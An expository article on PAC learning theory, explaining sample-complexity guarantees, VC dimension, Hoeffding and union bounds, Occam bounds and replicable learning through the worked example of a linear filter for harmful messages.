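# PAC learning, VC dimension and what a sample-complexity guarantee asserts

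## The learning problem and its terms

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a mathematical framework for working out how many examples a computer needs to learn a rule from data. It belongs to statistical learning theory, a field between statistics and computer science. The typical result in PAC learning is a sample-complexity guarantee, a theorem that a certain number of examples is enough for a learning algorithm to return, with high probability, a rule whose error rate on new cases is close to the best in a stated family of rules. The VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich such a family is. For yes/no rules, it largely determines how many examples the guarantee requires.

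Much of classical statistics describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and it often assumes that the data have a particular shape, such as the bell curve. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) contrasts this with learning theory, whose results hold for finite samples and are "distribution-free", meaning that they assume as little as possible about where the data come from. Such a guarantee can therefore apply to data that nobody knows how to model, as long as the examples come from the same source as the cases on which the rule will later be used.

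### A filter for harmful messages

Suppose the operator of a messaging service wants software that flags harmful messages. This is a supervised learning task, which means predicting the label of a new input from examples that already have labels. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (Simeone, 2018) explains supervised learning with a similar example, a spam filter. For each message, the operator's system computes 99 numbers, called features, such as the message's length, the number of links, the frequency of certain words and the age of the sender's account. Together these numbers are the *input*, x. The *label*, y, is 1 if a human reviewer judges the message harmful and 0 otherwise.

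A *predictor*, h, is any rule that turns an input into a label. The operator has chosen linear filters. A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the offset), and flags the message if the total is zero or more. With 99 weights and one offset, the filter has 100 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

The theory represents the unknown source of messages by a probability *distribution* D over pairs of inputs and labels. The learner knows nothing about D except what it can infer from the examples. D covers labels as well as inputs because the 99 input numbers do not capture everything about a message. A threat and a joke between friends may have identical features but deserve different labels. When that happens, no predictor can be right every time, even one built with full knowledge of D.

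The *sample*, S, is a sequence of m labeled messages. The standard assumption is that these examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution D. This assumption fails if, for example, one sender has posted 500 near-copies of the same text. Those copies carry little more information than one example, so a guarantee calculated as if they were 500 independent examples will be too strong.

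A *loss* is the penalty for a single prediction. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, which treats missed threats and false alarms as equally bad. An operator who minds missed threats more could set the loss at 1 for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm without changing the definitions that follow. The *true risk* of a predictor, L(h), is its expected loss on a fresh example from D. With the 0–1 loss, this is the probability that h mislabels the next message. The *empirical risk*, Lₛ(h), is the average loss of h on the sample. Under the 0–1 loss, a filter that mislabels 30 messages out of 1,000 has an empirical risk of 0.03. The operator cares about the true risk, which nobody can compute without knowing D, but can compute only the empirical risk, and nearly all of the theory concerns the gap between the two.

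The *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of predictors that the learner is compared against. Here it contains every linear filter on the 99 features, one for each possible setting of the 100 parameters, so it is infinite. The operator must choose H before seeing the data, ideally using prior knowledge about the task. The *best-in-class risk*, L*, is the lowest true risk that any member of H attains. A small class makes it easier to find a filter close to the best one in the class, but even that one may be poor. If harmful messages differ from harmless ones in a way that no weighted sum of these features captures, L* will be high, and more data will not lower it.

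The obvious way to learn is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which returns a member of H with the lowest empirical risk. For the operator, this means choosing a setting of the 100 parameters that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, with ties broken in any way. ERM specifies what to return, but not how long a computer needs to find it. It is a *proper* learner because it always returns a member of H. An *improper* learner may return any predictor, such as a majority vote among several linear filters, but it is still compared with the best single linear filter. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that "improper" implies no fault and offer "representation independent learning" as a more neutral term.

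The operator's request also includes two numbers. The *accuracy parameter*, ε, is 0.01, so if the best linear filter errs on 3% of messages, the operator will accept a filter that errs on 4%. The *failure probability*, δ, is 0.001, and allows for samples that are misleading by chance. If one message in ten is harmful, about one in 200 samples of 50 messages will contain no harmful messages (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005), and ERM may then return a filter that never flags anything. Larger samples make misleading samples rarer but never rule them out, so the most anyone can promise is success on all but a fraction δ of possible samples.

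### One filter, fixed in advance

Assessing a single filter is easy if someone chose it before the data arrived. Suppose an engineer sets all 100 parameters from experience, and the operator then collects m labelled messages to test the filter. Its loss on each message is 0 or 1. Because the filter was fixed beforehand, these losses are independent draws of one random quantity with mean L(h), and the empirical risk is their average. The law of large numbers implies that this average approaches L(h) as m grows, but it does not give the size of the gap at any particular m.

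Hoeffding's inequality, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* traces to a paper of 1963, fills that hole. For losses between 0 and 1 and a predictor h fixed in advance,

P( |Lₛ(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²),

where P is the probability over the draw of the sample. The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. With ε = 0.01 it works out at 0.27 for 10,000 messages and at 0.037 for 20,000. For 1,000 messages it comes to more than 1, which is no information at all. To find the sample size that meets the operator's δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for m:

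m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2000) / 0.0002 ≈ 38,005.

So 38,005 labelled messages are enough. If the engineer's filter mislabels 760 of them, or 2%, the operator can report that its true risk is between 1% and 3%. This method produces a range that misses the true risk for at most one sample in a thousand.

This calculation does not depend on the number of features or the distribution. A filter with a million parameters would need the same 38,005 messages, provided that it too was fixed beforehand. Greater precision (a smaller ε) increases the required sample much more than greater confidence (a smaller δ) does. Halving ε to 0.005 quadruples the sample to about 152,000 messages, whereas making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500.

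### Choosing the filter with the same data

Few people set 100 weights by hand, so the operator will want to use the labelled messages to choose the filter. The calculation above then no longer applies.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the reason with an extreme case of overfitting, a spam filter that memorizes every e-mail a user has marked as spam. A similar filter for the messaging service would store the whole sample, return the stored label whenever an input exactly matches a stored one, and let everything else through. Its empirical risk is zero unless two identical inputs in the sample have different labels. If the features are so fine-grained that an exact match practically never recurs, the filter passes every new message and errs on every harmful one, so its true risk equals the share of harmful messages in the traffic. If that share is one half, as in their textbook's formal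 version of the example, the true risk is 1/2 whether the sample has 38,005 messages or 38 million.

Applying Hoeffding's formula to this rule would give a probability of at most 0.001 that the empirical and true risks differ by more than 0.01, but they always differ by 0.5. This does not contradict the inequality, which requires the losses to be independent draws with mean L(h). That condition holds only when h does not depend on the sample, and the memorizing rule depends on every message in it. The rule's loss on each sampled message is zero by construction, while its expected loss on a fresh message is 1/2.

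The same failure can occur without memorizing. Suppose a pool contains 1,048,576 filters (2 to the 20th power), each of which labels every possible input by a single coin toss, so each has a true risk of one half. The chance that a particular filter labels 20 messages correctly is one in 1,048,576, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that a filter chosen beforehand is good. But the chance that at least one filter in the pool gets all 20 right is about 63%. An operator who searches the pool for the best performer will therefore probably find a filter with a perfect score, even though its true risk is one half. ERM over the linear filters searches an infinite pool in the same way. Linear filters are much less arbitrary than coin tosses, which helps a great deal, but Hoeffding's inequality for one filter doesn't show how much.

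Selection can also happen before the learning algorithm starts. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst uses the data to choose variables, fits a linear model to them, and then applies a textbook significance test to the same data without accounting for the selection. The operator would repeat this mistake by starting from several thousand candidate features and keeping the 99 that best track the labels in the sample. The finished filter has 100 parameters, but the search covered the linear filters on every possible set of 99 features, so the hypothesis class would have to include all of those filters.

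One solution is to hold back some data. The operator trains the filter on some of the messages by any method, then measures its performance on 38,005 others not used in training. Because the filter was chosen without using those messages, Hoeffding's inequality applies again. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats this split into training and test data as the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. The protection weakens once the operator looks at the test score, adjusts the filter and tests again on the same messages, because the filter now depends on the test data too. How much harm this does in practice is an empirical question. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred competitions on Kaggle. Contestants on this platform repeatedly check their models against one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decides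 the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which is reassuring about competitions of that type but does not prove that the next case will be the same.

An operator can use a test set to certify a filter that already exists, but not to work out beforehand how many messages to collect so that training will produce a good one. Determining that number requires a bound on the gap between empirical and true risk that holds for every filter in H at once, and so covers whichever filter the search returns. This property is called *uniform convergence*.

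### Where the theory came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed the mathematics of uniform convergence in Moscow, where learning machines were a popular research subject in the 1960s (Bottou 2013, *In hindsight*). They had drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis 1971) starts from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the relative frequency of one event approaches its probability, and points out that many applications require judging a whole class of events from a single sample. If the event is "this filter mislabels the message", its probability is the true risk and its relative frequency is the empirical risk. The paper shows that uniform convergence can fail even in very simple examples and gives conditions under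 which it holds whatever the distribution. Its cases include half-spaces, which are exactly the regions that a linear filter flags. Their 1974 book, *Theory of Pattern Recognition*, applied the idea to learning. According to Bottou, this let them separate three questions that earlier arguments had confused: how well the model can approximate the truth, how well the sample identifies a good setting of the model, and how hard the computation is.

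In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Leslie Valiant (1984), who came to the subject from the theory of computation, treats learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. He investigates which classes of concepts a machine can learn in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) extended Valiant's model from logical formulas to regions of space and applied Vapnik and Chervonenkis's methods to it. They proved that a class can be learned from a sample whose size does not depend on the distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Their learner may return a hypothesis from outside the class, because that is sometimes easier to compute. In July 1989, Kulkarni called the theorem fundamental in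 *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*. The theorem places no limit on computing time, which Blumer and colleagues take up separately. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also treat computing time separately, and use the name PAC learning even when they ignore it.

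## What the guarantee says and what it leaves unsaid

A theorem that tells the operator how many messages to collect has to be about the learning algorithm, because the filter does not exist yet. *Understanding Machine Learning* defines two versions of such a guarantee. The older version assumes that the problem is *realizable*, meaning that some hypothesis in H has a true risk of zero. Write A(S) for the predictor that an algorithm A returns when it receives the sample S. The class H is *PAC learnable* if there are an algorithm A and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every realizable distribution D, and every sample size of at least m(ε, δ),

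P( L(A(S)) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability over the draw of S, an i.i.d. sample from D.

The *agnostic* version drops the assumption that a perfect hypothesis exists. D may be any distribution over inputs and labels, and the algorithm only has to come close to the best member of the class:

P( L(A(S)) ≤ L* + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

When L* is zero, the two inequalities are the same. The operator needs the agnostic version because messages with identical features can have different correct labels. This version generally takes more data, and it limits only how far the error can exceed L*, which is unknown and may be high.

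### One sample size for every distribution

Both definitions fix the function m(ε, δ) before D, so the sample size may depend on the class, the accuracy and the failure probability, but it has to work for every allowed distribution. The *sample complexity* is the smallest function that does this. Most published formulas give an upper bound on it, so they produce a sample size that is sufficient but may be larger than necessary. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, describes the agnostic definition as an extremely worst-case notion, since someone who knows more about D may need fewer examples.

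An urn example in Valiant's 1984 paper shows what the order of the clauses means. The urn contains a very large number of marbles of S different types, in unknown proportions. Someone wants to draw enough marbles that, with probability above 99%, the types they have seen make up at least 99% of the urn. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where h is 100 here. For ten types this comes to 2,921 draws, whatever the proportions are.

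If the number of types is unlimited, some number of draws is still enough for any particular urn, because the share of marbles belonging to unseen types shrinks towards zero as the draws continue. But no single number is enough for every urn. After 2,921 draws from an urn with a million equally common types, the types seen make up less than 0.3% of the marbles. PAC learnability requires one sample size that works for every distribution, so it fails here even though each distribution has a sufficient sample size of its own. Sutherland makes the same point about classes that are not PAC learnable. For every learner and every sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner does badly, but there may be no single distribution on which it does badly at every sample size.

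### Two different probabilities

The accuracy parameter ε limits the error of the filter in use. In the realizable case, a filter with a true risk of 0.01 will make about 10,000 errors in a million messages. In the agnostic case with L* at 3%, an ε of 0.01 allows about 40,000 errors, compared with about 30,000 for the best linear filter. Some allowance is unavoidable because a finite sample misses fine details of D. If a certain kind of threat makes up one message in 100,000, a sample of 38,005 messages has about a two-in-three chance of containing no example of it.

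The failure probability δ is the maximum allowed chance that training produces a filter that misses the target. If 1,000 companies each train a filter on their own independent sample, with δ = 0.001, the expected number of filters that miss the target is at most one. The definition doesn't limit how bad such a filter can be. Its owner also gets no warning, because there is no way of knowing whether a sample is unrepresentative, as lecture notes from Leipzig University point out. If all 1,000 companies instead copy one company's filter, the expected number of bad filters is still at most one, but either all of them are good or all are bad. In Sutherland's definition, δ also covers any random choices the algorithm makes during training, such as a random starting point.

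Adding ε and δ loses information. In the realizable case, the chance that a newly trained filter gets a new message wrong is at most ε + δ, or 0.011. A learner that returned a perfect filter 98.9% of the time and an always-wrong filter the other 1.1% would have the same average error rate of 0.011, but few operators would consider it equivalent. To simplify his results, Valiant bounded both probabilities by 1/h, using the single parameter h, but he noted that two separate parameters would be more precise.

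### Before and after the sample

Before the draw, S is random, so A(S) and its true risk are random too. After training, the operator has one filter with 100 fixed numbers in it, and its true risk is a fixed number that either meets the target or does not. The guarantee's probability of 0.999 is over the draw of S, so it does not follow that this trained filter has a risk below ε with probability 0.999. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares this with a confidence interval, where the probability is likewise over the random draw of the dataset.

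A very small class shows why. Suppose H contains only two filters, one that flags nothing and one that flags every message with a link. One of them is perfect, but the operator does not know which. They disagree only about messages with links, so one labelled message with a link is enough to identify the perfect filter. If the sample contains no links, the learner returns the filter that flags nothing. Its error can exceed 1% only if links appear in more than 1% of messages and the sample contains none. For a sample of 688 messages, the probability of this is below 0.99^688, or about 0.00099. So 688 messages are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, whatever the distribution.

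The figure of 0.999 is the success rate over all the samples the operator might have drawn, and it can be the wrong figure once the operator knows more about the sample actually drawn. If the operator finds a link in it, the filter is certainly perfect and 0.999 is too low. If the sample has no links, but the operator knows from the server logs that 2% of all messages have them, the sample is one of the misleading ones. The filter is then either perfect or wrong on 2% of messages, and the operator has no reason from the data to favour either possibility.

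*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) is a philosophical paper on why learning algorithms should trade fit for simplicity. It makes the general point that a guarantee stated before sampling does not entail that a particular hypothesis selected for its low training error probably has a low true risk. In the theorem, "probably" refers to a frequency over samples, but in that conclusion it would have to express a degree of belief. Moving from the first to the second takes a further step of reasoning, for which Sterkenburg gives two candidates, named after the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman.

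Fisher's disjunction is that either the training error is close to the true risk or something exceptional has happened. It is reasonable to rule out the exceptional, so the training error is close to the true risk. An operator with no server logs could argue this way from a sample of 688 messages, none of which contains a link. Either links appear in at most 1% of messages, so that even the wrong filter is accurate enough, or an event with probability below 0.001 has occurred. The argument works only while the operator lacks the server logs, which would show that the exceptional event did occur.

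Neyman's step is about behaviour. An operator who always acts on the training error, for example by discarding the filter and starting again with another class whenever the error is high, will go wrong only a small fraction of the time in the long run. This supports the policy but no conclusion about the filter now in use. Sterkenburg notes that a test set does not remove the difficulty, because the bound on the test error also concerns samples not yet drawn. He does not pursue the matter further and accepts that guarantees of this type provide a justification. Anyone who wants to attach a probability to this particular filter would have to start with a prior probability for each possible D, which a distribution-free theorem does not use.

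### Where the assumptions enter

Multiplying 688 probabilities together to get 0.99^688 is correct only if the messages are independent. If 2% of messages contain links, an independent sample of 688 messages has about one chance in a million of containing none, but a sample made of 688 copies of one randomly chosen message has a 98% chance. Aaronson uses the same example, a single random point repeated, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15*. He adds that it is not enough for every group of k examples to be independent, for any fixed k, so the operator cannot establish independence by checking pairs of messages for correlation. He also mentions a result showing that a form of PAC learning is still possible with certain dependent samples.

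The guarantee holds for any distribution D, but it doesn't cover changes in the traffic, because the sample and the later messages have to come from the same D. Suppose that links appear in one message in 1,000 and that all messages with links are harmful. About half of all samples of 688 messages will contain no links, and the learner will then return the filter that flags nothing. Its true risk is 0.001, well within the target. If spammers start adding links a month later and 30% of messages have them, the filter will be wrong about 30% of the time, although the guarantee was correct. Sterkenburg cites disagreement over how often the i.i.d. assumption is plausible. Peter Grünwald considers it quite realistic in some situations, while Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. Sterkenburg adds that even where the assumption is reasonable during training, a later shift in the distribution undermines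 the definition of true risk itself. Message filters are especially exposed to such shifts, because senders change what they write in response to the filter.

The class must also stay fixed. Suppose the operator is unhappy with the training error of the best linear filter and adds squares of the features, then cubes, and so on until the errors disappear. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a polynomial that such a search could reach. With a single feature x, it is the negative of the product of (x − xᵢ)² over all the harmful messages xᵢ in the sample. This polynomial is zero at those messages and negative everywhere else, so a filter that flags values of zero or more has memorized them. A sample size calculated for linear filters does not cover a search that could have ended with such a polynomial.

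The operator could have accounted for the search by using *structural risk minimization*, a method from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book. It fixes a sequence of classes in advance and gives each a share of δ, say half for linear filters, a quarter for quadratic ones, and so on. The resulting bound holds for all the classes at once but is looser for the richer ones.

### What an average can hide

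The true risk is an average over all messages, so it can be low while the filter fails completely for some of the people who use the service. Suppose 1% of messages are in Welsh, and the filter mislabels every one of them and nothing else. Its true risk is 0.01, which meets the target in the realizable case, but all 10,000 errors in a million messages fall on Welsh speakers.

The overall risk does limit the error rate within each group, to at most the overall risk divided by the group's share of messages. If the overall risk is 1%, a group that sends 20% of messages has an error rate of at most 5%. For a group that sends 1% of messages, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. An operator who wants the same guarantee for Welsh speakers has to apply it to the distribution of Welsh messages alone, which means collecting the full number of examples in Welsh.

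The average also gives missed threats and false alarms equal weight, so if 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that never flags anything has a true risk of only 0.01.

### Valiant's original model

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Valiant's 1984 paper, usually credited with the PAC model, used a different model that treats the two kinds of error separately. In the message-filter example, the learner receives only harmful messages, drawn at random. It may also make *membership queries*, in which it constructs any message and asks whether that message is harmful. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a filter that misses at most a fraction ε of harmful messages and never flags a harmless one.

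The ban on false alarms applies to every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever send, so it differs in kind from a limit on how often they occur. A filter that labels 99.99% of messages correctly meets a PAC learner's error target of 0.01, but one false alarm disqualifies it in Valiant's model. Valiant wrote that he ruled out false alarms only because the classes he was studying did not require them. To allow them, he would have needed a second distribution, over the negative examples. In related work from the same year, he remarked that one may want to discuss the attributes of elephants without discussing those of non-elephants.

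The stricter requirement changes which classes are learnable. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with a VC dimension of 1, the lowest value for a class in which there is anything to learn. There are infinitely many inputs, and either all of them are harmful or all but one are. The exception could be any input. An ordinary PAC learner can flag everything except a harmless input that appears in the sample. Its error can exceed 1% only if the harmless input makes up more than 1% of the traffic and is absent from the sample, so 688 examples are again enough.

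In Valiant's model the same class is not learnable. The learner sees some harmful inputs and queries some others, which, unless it is lucky, are harmful too. Any input it has not checked could be the exception, so it can safely flag only the inputs it has confirmed are harmful. If the harmful messages are spread evenly over enough different inputs, the filter misses nearly all of them.

Hanneke and colleagues show that linear filters on two or more real-valued features are not learnable from positive examples alone but become learnable with membership queries. The number of examples and queries their method needs is polynomial in the number of features, but its running time is not polynomial. The learner must be free to query any combination of feature values, which for the operator would include combinations that no real message has. If every feature is a yes/no value and the learner can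 query only such values, linear filters are no longer learnable with polynomially many examples and queries. For each combination, some linear filter flags all the others, so the problem of the single exception returns.

### Which filter comes back

PAC learning limits the risk of the returned filter but does not determine which filter is returned. Two teams that train on independent samples will both meet the target with probability at least 0.998, but their filters may differ. In the realizable case, when both meet it, each filter mislabels at most 1% of messages, so the two disagree on at most 2%, or up to 20,000 messages in a million.

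A *replicable* learner has to return exactly the same predictor in both cases. Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues call an algorithm ρ-replicable if, for every distribution, two runs on independent samples give the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. The runs must share their internal random choices, because otherwise even estimating an average can become impossible to replicate. Researchers could then check a published result on their own data and rule out cherry-picking of the original sample.

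Replicability takes more data. For a finite class of |H| hypotheses in the realizable case, ordinary PAC learning needs a number of examples proportional to at most (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, construct classes for which any replicable learner needs on the order of (log|H|)^(3/2)/ε examples, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. If log|H| grows 100-fold, the ordinary requirement grows about 100-fold and the replicable one about 1,000-fold. The proof covers only classes with a VC dimension of at least 10^11 and ε, δ and ρ of at most 0.0001, so it shows how the number of examples needed grows but not how many the operator's filter would need.

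Larsen and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches this bound on their own hard examples. They say they are divided on whether some other class is harder, which remains an open question. Earlier work had already shown that the number of samples needed in the agnostic case grows roughly with the square of log|H|.

An infinite class can be replicably learnable only if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stronger requirement than a finite VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner must predict labels one at a time. Even the class of cut-offs on one real-valued feature has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing a point between the highest value labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, and declare the prediction wrong each time. So no learner for the operator's linear filters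 can be fully replicable for every distribution. If the requirement is weakened so that two runs only have to agree with high probability on any one given message, rather than on all messages at once, the number of examples needed in the realizable case grows in proportion to the VC dimension, as in ordinary PAC learning.

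## Computing a sample size for a finite class

The 38,005 messages that certify one filter fixed in advance do not cover a search through many filters. The simplest way to cover the search is to count the filters and allow for the chance that any one of them looks better on the sample than it really is. This works for any finite class, and a computer makes the operator's class finite. If the software stores each of the 100 parameters in 32 bits, a filter is a string of 3,200 bits, so there are at most 2^3200 filters, or about 10^963. The formulas below use the natural logarithm of that number:

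ln|H| = 3,200 × ln 2 ≈ 2,218.

*Understanding Machine Learning* calls this step the "discretization trick" and recommends it for rough estimates.

### If one of the filters is perfect

In the realizable case, ERM always returns a filter that makes no mistakes on the sample, because at least one such filter exists. A filter is bad if its true risk is above ε. Training can fail only if some bad filter labels every message in the sample correctly.

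A single bad filter labels a random message correctly with probability below 1 − ε. Because the messages are independent, it labels all m of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

The *union bound* extends this to the whole class. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. There are at most |H| bad filters, so

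P( some bad filter makes no mistakes on S ) ≤ |H| · e^(−εm).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the operator, this is (2,218.07 + 6.91) / 0.01, or 222,498 messages. With that many messages, a particular bad filter has about a 10^−966 chance of a perfect score. Multiplying that chance by the number of filters, 10^963, brings the total back to 0.001.

The bound covers every bad filter at once, so it holds however ERM breaks ties. Blumer and colleagues state the theorem for any method that returns a member of the class consistent with the sample.

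### If none of them is perfect

In the agnostic case even the best filter makes mistakes, so a mistake no longer rules a filter out. The operator has to compare error rates instead, and needs the empirical risk of every filter to be close to its true risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap larger than some margin α to 2 · exp(−2mα²) for one filter, and the union bound multiplies this by |H|:

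P( some h in H has |Lₛ(h) − L(h)| > α ) ≤ 2|H| · exp(−2mα²).

The margin has to be half of ε, because ERM can be misled twice. The filter it returns may look better than it is by α, and the best filter in the class, h*, may look worse than it is by α. If no gap exceeds α, then

L(A(S)) ≤ Lₛ(A(S)) + α ≤ Lₛ(h*) + α ≤ L(h*) + 2α.

The middle step holds because ERM returned a filter with the lowest empirical risk. Setting α = ε/2 and solving for m gives

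m ≥ 2 · ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

The operator now needs about 44.5 million messages, 200 times as many as in the realizable case. Nearly all of the increase comes from dividing by ε² instead of ε. Telling an error rate of 3% from one of 4% takes far more data than observing a filter make a single mistake.

An operator who only wants the reported training error to be close to the true error can use α = 0.01 instead of 0.005. About 11.1 million messages are then enough to put every filter's empirical risk within one percentage point of its true risk. The same precision took 38,005 messages for one filter fixed in advance, so using the same messages to choose a filter from the whole class and estimate its error multiplies the requirement by about 293.

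### Where each assumption enters

The realizable derivation relies on independence to multiply m probabilities together, and Hoeffding's inequality also assumes it. Identical distribution matters less here. In an exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning*, each message comes from its own distribution, as might happen if traffic drifted during data collection. If the messages are still independent and one filter in the class labels all of them correctly, the realizable bound holds for the average of those distributions. The operator would then have a guarantee for the mixture of traffic during the collection period, but not for next month's traffic.

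The formula for the agnostic case also assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1. If they lie between a and b, the sample size is multiplied by (b − a)². If an operator assigns a loss of 5 to a missed threat and 1 to a false alarm, losses range from 0 to 5, and an ε of 0.01 requires 1.1 billion messages. But an ε of 0.01 is also stricter on that scale. With ε = 0.05 the sample size is 44.5 million again, because it depends on the range and ε only through their ratio.

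The union bound requires a list of filters that does not depend on the sample. An operator would therefore be wrong to set |H| to 1 because only the trained filter will be used. The realizable formula would then give just 691 messages, but that number is valid only for a filter fixed in advance, and the trained filter is chosen using the sample.

The filters do not have to be independent. Two nearly identical filters go wrong on nearly the same samples, and the union bound counts those samples twice. The result is still valid, but the sample size is larger than necessary.

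### The price of accuracy and of confidence

The table shows what happens to the operator's sample size when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

| | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001, 32 bits per parameter | 222,498 | 44.5 million |
| ε halved to 0.005 | 444,996 | 178.1 million |
| δ divided by 1,000, to 0.000001 | 223,189 | 44.7 million |
| 64 bits per parameter | 444,305 | 88.9 million |

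Halving ε doubles the required sample size in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case. Dividing δ by 1,000 adds only about 0.3% in both cases, because δ enters through its logarithm, and ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 is small compared with 2,218. In the realizable case, an operator who doubled the sample could either halve ε or keep ε at 0.01 and reduce δ to about 10^−969. Reducing δ that far would have little practical value, because the chance that the messages were not independent is far greater.

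The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. Moving from 32 to 64 bits hardly changes what the filters do, but it roughly doubles the required number of messages. The method also counts different strings of bits as different filters even when they label every message the same way. For example, doubling all 100 parameters never changes a label.

Counting distinct behaviours instead of strings does not solve the problem. Blumer and colleagues consider linear filters on n yes/no features, of which there are between 2^(n(n−1)/2) and 2^(n²) distinct ones. With 99 features, there are at least 2^4851 filters, too many to represent in 3,200 bits. The realizable formula then gives a sample size between 337,000 and 680,000 messages. This sample size grows with the square of the number of features, but would grow only linearly if a bound based on the VC dimension replaced ln|H|.

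### A shorter description needs less data

The union bound so far gives every filter the same share of δ. The operator can instead divide δ unequally among filters, as structural risk minimization does among classes, by basing each share on the length of the filter's description. The operator fixes a language that describes every filter in bits, where no description is the beginning of another. A filter h whose description is |h| bits long then receives the share δ · 2^(−|h|).

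By *Kraft's inequality*, these shares add up to at most δ. Suppose we toss a coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, until the string matches a description. The chance of stopping at a particular description of length |h| is 2^(−|h|), and the chances for all descriptions add up to at most 1.

Repeating the realizable derivation with these shares gives the *Occam bound*, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter that makes no mistakes on the sample satisfies

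L(h) ≤ (|h| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

In the agnostic case, Hoeffding's inequality gives

L(h) ≤ Lₛ(h) + √( (|h| · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The class can now be infinite, provided each filter has a finite description. If every description is 3,200 bits long, the realizable version reduces to the finite-class formula.

Suppose the operator's language has two kinds of filter, linear filters and lists of conditions, and the first bit indicates which kind follows. A linear filter takes 3,200 more bits. A list of conditions, such as "more than three links and an account less than a week old", takes 4 bits for the number of conditions and 20 for each condition: 7 for the feature, 12 for the cut-off and 1 for the direction. A rule with two conditions therefore takes 1 + 4 + 2 × 20 = 45 bits. If it makes no mistakes on 3,810 messages, that is enough to show that its true risk is at most 0.01. A linear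 filter would have to make no mistakes on about 222,600 messages to get the same guarantee.

The agnostic bound can be lower for a rule that fits the sample less well. With 38,005 messages, the square-root term is 2.3 percentage points for the 45-bit rule and 17.1 for a linear filter. If the short rule errs on 3% of the sample and the linear filter on 1%, their true risks are at most 5.3% and 18.1%. The linear filter may still have the lower true risk, but the bounds from this sample don't guarantee it. Choosing the filter with the lowest bound is called *minimum description length* learning.

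The name "Occam" refers to the old principle of preferring simpler explanations and comes from *Occam's razor* (1987), an earlier paper by Blumer's team. It showed that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is enough for learning in Valiant's sense. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) present this result in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* as one of two classical links between learning and data compression. A filter that just lists the labels of m messages takes at least m bits, so its Occam bound is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, which is too large to be useful. The bound becomes informative when the filter's description is much shorter than the list of labels it reproduces.

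None of this shows that simple rules are more likely to be true. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) argues that the bound works because short descriptions are scarce, and illustrates this with a scarce set of mostly very long programs. The set contains every rule whose number, in a list of all possible rules, is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than the sample size. For a sample of 1,000, it contains 168 rules. Most are enormous programs, but a perfect score on the sample by one of them is as good a sign of accuracy on new data as a perfect score by one of 168 short rules.

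The philosopher Daniel Herrmann goes further and proposes an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches only the most complex hypotheses and, he claims, needs no more data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses to search, because descriptions can grow without limit. Starting with short descriptions also has a practical advantage, because a learner that knows nothing about the target can keep raising the permitted length until the target falls within it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis still agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to believe simpler hypotheses.

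The length of a filter's description also depends on the language. *Understanding Machine Learning* notes that another language could give the long filter 3 bits and the short one 100,000. Either language gives a valid bound if it was chosen independently of the sample. Choosing one is a weak commitment to some filters over others. An operator who assigns the winning filter a short code after training has made no such commitment, so the bound may not hold.

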